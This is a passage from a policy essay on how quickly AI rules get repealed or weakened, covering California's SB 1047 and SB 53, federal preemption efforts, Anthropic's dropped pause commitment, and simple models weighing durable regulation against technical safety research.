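Newsom's reasons for the veto resemble the argument for reversible rules. He wrote that "adaptability is critical" for such a young technology, and objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted a law based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do, and asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. But AI companies had lobbied hard against the bill, and a governor worried about their opposition could have given the same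 reasons.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new model when they release it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, independent audits and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

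The expert report helps explain why SB 53 covers transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which it recommended. It does less to explain why the law omits third-party assessment, which the experts also considered valuable. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

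Even so, SB 53 is better designed for learning than the other laws described here. It took effect in January 2026. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary of the incidents that developers report, and its technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered. Legislators can ignore the recommendations, but unlike Colorado's legislators, they will have information from applying the law before they decide whether to change it. They could add stricter duties if the reports showed a need for them.

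California also fits the pattern Freitas-Groff found in Congress, where failed bills often return in a weaker form. SB 1047 would have begun to take effect in January 2025, so the veto delayed regulation by about a year. It also permanently changed what the first law required.

### Banning state rules and controlling agencies

Some American politicians want to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept them, and called for a federal law to override them.

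Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws argue that companies cannot follow fifty different laws, and that the strictest state would effectively regulate the whole country. This is a reasonable case for a national standard, but a ban without one would make the absence of rules hard to reverse. If a state then found that an AI system was harming its residents, its legislature could not respond until Congress lifted the ban, which would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. An executive order is weaker because it can't repeal a state law and the next president can revoke it.

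The House's version would have expired after ten years, which is a long time in AI. It would also have stopped the experiments from which Congress might learn what to put in a good national standard. Someone who opposes early AI laws because they might last too long has the same reason to oppose a long ban on them.

The Supreme Court has made federal regulation easier to change. Federal Trade Commission members serve staggered seven-year terms, and a 1935 ruling had let presidents remove them only for misconduct or neglect. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging either. The court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that he could do so.

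The ruling lets a new president replace the people who decide which cases to bring, so enforcement can now change within weeks of an election. The president still cannot cancel an agency's regulations. To repeal one, commissioners have to give notice, consider comments and defend the repeal in court. In December 2025, before the ruling but after Trump had removed its Democratic members, the commission set aside an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. It said, among other reasons, that the order burdened innovation.

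A president could also use this power to dismiss commissioners whom an industry had captured, but nothing in the ruling makes that more likely than dismissing commissioners who enforce the law well. The ruling ties enforcement more closely to elections, which makes both good and bad agency policy easier to reverse. It would probably apply to a new AI regulator with similar powers, which would make it harder to give that regulator stable, independent leadership.

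### A company's promise

Companies can undo their own commitments more easily than governments can repeal laws. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause the training or release of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally and promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and its plans for reducing them.

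Anthropic had applied the policy for more than two years and had tightened its safeguards under it, but had never had to pause. Drawing partly on that experience, the company said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, and that it doubted it could meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that pausing while less careful competitors continued would not make the world safer.

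The argument about competitors may be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals. Critics see the change as a broken promise. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers of a November 2026 statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the change.

Of these changes, Anthropic's thus drew on the most experience and faced the fewest checks, since no legislature had to vote on it and no court could object. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to withdraw the promise. A law that bound every developer would remove the argument about domestic competitors, but not the one about foreign competitors.

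### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well while the industry's had done poorly. A ban on state AI laws that includes no national protections has probably become harder to pass, since such a ban passed the House only under Republican control.

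Trump can still veto any bill, and Democrats are far from the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. An AI law passed before 2029 will therefore almost certainly need some support from both parties. That may make it weaker, but it should also make it safer from repeal, because a statute is most at risk when a united party that opposed it returns to power. The voluntary testing scheme lacks this protection because Trump or a successor could end it with a signature.

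The elections will also give Colorado and California new governors in January 2027, because neither Polis nor Newsom could run again. Colorado's new attorney general will take office within days of the new law taking effect and will decide how seriously to enforce it.

| Rule | What changed | Time after adoption | Applied before the change? | Reason given, and other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
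| US executive order on AI | Trump revoked it; some agency policies survived, and voluntary model testing returned in 2026 | Under 15 months | Yes, in large part | Barriers to innovation, with no evidence cited; change of president |
| Colorado's AI Act | Legislators delayed it, then replaced risk management and impact assessments with notices, explanations and human review | 2 years | No | Balance between protection and cost, after consultation; lawsuit and industry criticism |
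| EU duties for high-risk AI | Legislators postponed them by 12 or 16 months | About 25 months | No | Late standards and national authorities; concern about cost |
| EU duty to train staff | Legislators softened it | About 25 months | Yes, for about 17 months | Companies' experience and the burden on small firms |
| California's SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it; the narrower SB 53 became law a year later | Never adopted | No | Need for adaptable, evidence-based rules; industry lobbying |
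| Anthropic's commitment to pause | The company dropped it and promised regular risk reports | About 29 months | Yes, but it never had to pause | Unclear tests and the limits of acting alone; competition |

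## Revisable policy compared with technical research

Governments revoked or rewrote several AI rules within about two years of adopting them. The more likely those rules were to do good, the more this should worry a donor who funds policy work.

### How repeal changes the value of a rule

Suppose a rule brings a benefit worth *v* a year while it stays in force. If the discount rate is *r* and the repeal rate is *h*, the rule is worth *v* ÷ (*r* + *h*) today. The repeal rate works like extra discounting, because later benefits count for less when the rule may be repealed before they arrive.

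In this illustration, a new rule has probability *p* of being good and bringing a benefit of 10 a year. Otherwise it does harm worth 10 a year. The discount rate is 5%. At an annual repeal rate of 2%, a rule lasts 50 years on average, and a good one is worth 10 ÷ (0.05 + 0.02), or about 143. At a repeal rate of 20%, a rule lasts five years on average, and a good one is worth 10 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20), or 40. Even the 2% rate is about ten times the average repeal rate for the narrowly passed policies in Freitas-Groff's study.

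| Repeal rate of good rules | Repeal rate of bad rules | Expected value if *p* = 0.6 | Expected value if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 28.6 | −28.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 8.0 | −8.0 |
| 2% | 20% | 69.7 | 33.1 |
| 20% | 2% | −33.1 | −69.7 |

When governments repeal good and bad rules at the same rate, faster repeal only moves a rule's expected value closer to zero, whether that value is positive or negative. This reduces the expected loss from a rule that is probably bad, but not passing the rule would avoid the loss completely. Defenders of reversible rules therefore need to show either that governments repeal bad rules faster than good ones or that the rule in question is likely to be bad, and only the first gives anyone a reason to campaign for the rule.

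If governments quickly repeal bad rules and leave good ones alone, a new rule is worth passing whenever its chance of being good is above about 22%. This would be very useful under deep uncertainty, because experts who put the chance at 40% and 60% could agree to try the rule. But if an industry defends the rules it has captured and gets the others repealed, the chance has to be above about 78%.

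Making rules easier to repeal would probably raise the repeal rates of both good and bad rules. If a rule has a 60% chance of being good, raising the repeal rate of bad rules from 2% to 20% is worthwhile only if the rate for good rules stays below about 8.5%. If the chance is 90%, that limit falls to about 2.6%. A donor who is confident in a rule therefore has little reason to want it easy to repeal, unless governments are much more selective about which rules they repeal than the studies of repeal suggest.

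### Whether a rule lasts until it is needed

The formula assumes that a rule does the same amount of good every year, but a safety rule may be needed mostly just before a dangerous release. If repeal can happen at any moment, at a constant rate *h*, the chance that a rule is still in force after *t* years is e^(−*ht*).

| Years until the rule is needed | Chance it is in force at a 2% repeal rate | Chance it is in force at a 20% repeal rate |
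|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 82% |
| 3 | 94% | 55% |
| 10 | 82% | 14% |

A high repeal rate is therefore much less of a problem if the danger is close, and in November 2026 several forecasters concluded that it might be. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had the shortest timeline in the group for AI that could replace those researchers, and he gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

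Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. It also ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but removed the evidence for this from the public version.

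Forecasts like these can change a lot within a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same group, had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

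If the danger does arrive in 2027, a greater risk than repeal is that a good rule does not exist yet or that legislators have postponed its start. Even at a 20% repeal rate, a rule in force at the start of the year has an 82% chance of lasting until the end. Real repeals also cluster after elections, and the next American president does not take office until January 2029.

Forecasts that the danger will arrive soon therefore weaken both the objection that policy can be undone and the reply to it. A bad rule would also have an 82% chance of lasting the year, and officials would have only months to discover that it was bad. In Listokin's main example, lawmakers needed a full year to judge a new policy. Slow research loses value too, because a method that takes five years to develop cannot help with a danger that arrives in one, unless AI does much of the research.

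Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work whether or not 2027 is the decisive year. If a rule is equally likely to be needed in one year or in ten, the chance that it will still be in force when needed is about 90% with a 2% annual repeal rate and 48% with a 20% rate. So even a donor who is unsure about the forecasts has a good reason to care how long a rule lasts.

The need for rules may also continue after the first dangerous system appears. Carlsmith thinks of restraint less as a single pause than as safeguards that apply again at each new level of ability. A rule needed for six years has an 89% chance of lasting that long at the lower repeal rate and a 30% chance at the higher one.

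### What the calculation leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is irreversible harm that occurs while no rule is in place. It gives good and bad rules equal and opposite values, but a rule that prevents a catastrophe may do far more good than a mistaken rule does harm. Suppose a good rule is worth 100 a year, a bad one still does 10 a year in harm, and the chance of a good one is only 40%. The expected value is then 486 if the repeal rate is 2% for both kinds and 136 if it is 20%. Repealing bad rules faster than good ones also becomes less useful. If bad rules faced a 20% repeal rate, raising the rate for good rules from 2% to 3% would be enough to erase the gain.

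*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), an essay from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, relies on a similar imbalance. It estimates that the group's proposed AI law would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. Valuing each life at $1 million, it calculates that a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. By the same method, a law that lasted five years would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by about 1 in 190,000.

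The essay also describes a hypothetical law that prevents an AI-assisted pandemic in 2028 but becomes obsolete before 2032. The example is a good argument that temporary protection can be worthwhile. But the estimate of the law's cost includes only compliance and administration. A law that protected established companies, or took safety staff away from more useful work, could do much more harm than the estimate includes.

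A rule can also provoke political opposition that outlasts it. In the discussion beneath *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a reader argued that Biden's executive order had turned Republicans against AI safety, on which they had been fairly neutral. The essay's author thought the opposition was weaker than that, but agreed that campaigners should have found Republican supporters first. Trump's own testing order of June 2026 suggests that the opposition was not permanent, at least on computer security. But if a short-lived rule does make the next one harder to pass, repealing it does not undo all its effects.

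Some mistaken restrictions may also do irreversible harm, for instance if a temporary ban becomes permanent or a law stops research that would have made AI safe. The calculation also assumes that a repealed rule never returns, which makes repeal look worse than it is when a later government can easily restore the rule. Finally, it treats *p* as known, but under deep uncertainty, people who disagree about whether a rule is more likely to help or to harm will also disagree about whether they want it to last.

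### What research needs in order to protect anyone

A published method for detecting deception in an AI model protects people only while developers use it, and they can stop at any time, although knowledge of the method remains.

Suppose one developer in five would use a safety method voluntarily, and a new law requires all of them to use it. With a 20% repeal rate, the law has a 55% chance of still being in force three years later, so the expected share of developers using the method is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.55), or 64%. With a 2% repeal rate the share is 95%, and without the law it is 20%. Repealing the law would therefore reverse most of the method's benefit, though a later government could require the method again without waiting for anyone to invent it.

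Regulation also depends on technical research. A legislature can require companies to show that their models do not deceive users, but companies cannot show this if nobody knows how to test for deception. Slow technical work can also delay a rule. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards were late.

Research results can lose their value even though nobody repeals them. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Jan Leike describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, expects many methods to start failing once models are far more capable than people. If a method has a 20% chance of becoming obsolete each year, its expected value falls as quickly as that of a rule with a 20% annual chance of repeal. Faster AI progress could make methods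 obsolete sooner.

Technical research is better than policy at discarding its failures. Researchers usually abandon a method because it has stopped working or someone has found a better one, while policy seems to lack a similarly selective way to repeal rules. Fashion and funding also influence what researchers work on, but an election does not force them to drop a method that works.

Permanence is a defect, however, when research is harmful. Some safety work may help people build more powerful systems or get around safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it once others have copies. At a discount rate of 5%, a result that does 10 units of harm a year forever does a total harm of 200, while a rule that does the same yearly harm but has a 20% annual repeal rate does 40. A donor who worries about lasting policy mistakes should also consider how long the harm from research would last.

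### Moving effort to advocacy, or keeping it in research

Many people on AI safety and effective altruism forums want the field to put more effort into advocacy, but few of their arguments depend on how long rules last. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that solving the technical problem would still leave political ones. A government could use obedient AI to make a tyranny permanent, or people could gradually lose influence as AI took over more of society's work. No method for making AI follow instructions determines whose instructions it should follow. These problems are a reason to do some policy work even if most rules are short-lived.

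*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) goes further and argues that research without regulation can do harm. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than their competitors do.
2. Following stricter safety standards slows a company down.
3. Reckless companies are more likely than cautious ones to cause a catastrophe.
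4. Without regulation, cautious companies adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend.

Each new safeguard then slows the cautious companies and helps a reckless one take the lead. The essay concludes that when policy is weak, strong research is worse than weak research. It recommends spending more on advocacy, preferably without cutting research.

The essay calls the second step perhaps the weakest, and METR's study gives some reason to doubt it. Anthropic, the essay's example of a cautious company, has been getting faster. Even reckless companies may adopt safeguards that cost little or attract customers. The essay is more persuasive about expensive safeguards, such as a long delay before release. Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its commitment to pause.

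This argument implies that repeal is more dangerous, though it does not start from the repeal rate. If a law requires an expensive safeguard and a new government repeals the law, cautious companies may keep the safeguard while others drop it. The country could then be worse off than if nobody had developed the safeguard. Anyone who accepts the essay's four steps should therefore want such laws to last, or at least want safeguards to become cheap before the laws lapse.

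Some people who favour advocacy are more optimistic about research. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argues for moving people out of governance research, not technical research, and predicts that companies will adopt most good technical ideas soon after someone invents them. If that is right, research can protect people even when laws fail. The prediction is most plausible for safeguards that also improve the product.

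A reader of the essay gave a related argument for continuing technical work. If researchers found a way to make AI safe at little extra cost, companies would have good commercial reasons to use it. The reader said that many people find this a more plausible bet than out-lobbying an industry that will be raising hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader considered neither this argument nor the essay's conclusive, and suggested funding both approaches. The reader also noted that few people are good at both AI research and advocacy. Donors can easily move money between the two fields, but a talented researcher may be a poor lobbyist, regardless of how long laws last.

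The LessWrong post's other main argument is that governance can give technical work more time. Reversibility matters to this argument, but less than it first appears. Carlsmith estimates that continued delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, depending on whether one counts only other threats to civilisation or also the deaths that safe, advanced AI might prevent. If research during a slowdown reduced the risk by one point a year, a slowdown that ended after three years would leave the risk three points lower, because the research would remain after the rule was gone.

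The time gained through restraint is useful only if someone does the research. Carlsmith expects a halt of several decades to be hard to sustain, partly because countries may leave an agreement when their leaders change. Restraint is therefore likely to be temporary, which is a reason to keep technical researchers working while it lasts. Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who want the field to more or less give up on technical progress, and thinks the research is worthwhile even for people who expect the problem to be difficult.

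A temporary slowdown might also lead companies to save up ideas and computing power, then advance very quickly when it ended. Society would then have less time to adapt to those advances, and some of the time gained would be lost. A rule that relaxed gradually as safeguards improved would reduce this risk, but a sudden repeal after an election would not.

### Skills and institutions that outlast a rule

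Even if a campaign's rule is later repealed or never passes, the people who ran the campaign know more about how legislatures work, and officials may know more about AI. Suppose a campaign wins a rule with a 60% chance of being good and a 20% repeal rate whatever its quality, which makes the rule worth 8 in the illustration. If the campaign also trains people whose work is worth 1 a year, and their skills have a 15% chance each year of becoming useless, the training adds 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15) = 5, even if the rule is repealed.

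However, political skills can go out of date quickly. Leicht considers the 2023 approach to AI safety policy obsolete because politics has changed. 80,000 Hours warns that many American policy jobs are open only to people whose party is in power, and that such work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other careers in AI governance. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* expresses doubt that learning about politics matters nearly as much as making a dangerous release less likely. A donor should therefore not fund a weak campaign mainly for the training it provides.

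An institution can outlast a rule but still lose some of the people who made it useful. The speaker in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about government AI safety institutes, was roughly the fifth person hired by the US institute and left on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. The institute survived under a new name. Former employees can use their knowledge elsewhere, but the government may have to find and train replacements, which is a particular problem for radical optionality.

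An institution can also change how long a rule lasts. An agency that collects good evidence may help legislators repeal bad rules and keep good ones, which would make reversible rules more valuable. But its staff may also defend every rule they administer because their jobs depend on it, which would make both good and bad rules harder to remove.

Technical projects also train people, some of whom later work for governments that need to test AI models. A donor who counts the skills gained from a policy campaign should also count those gained from research. If the skill gains are about equal, the comparison depends mostly on how likely the rule is to do good, how long it will last and whether developers would use the research without the rule.
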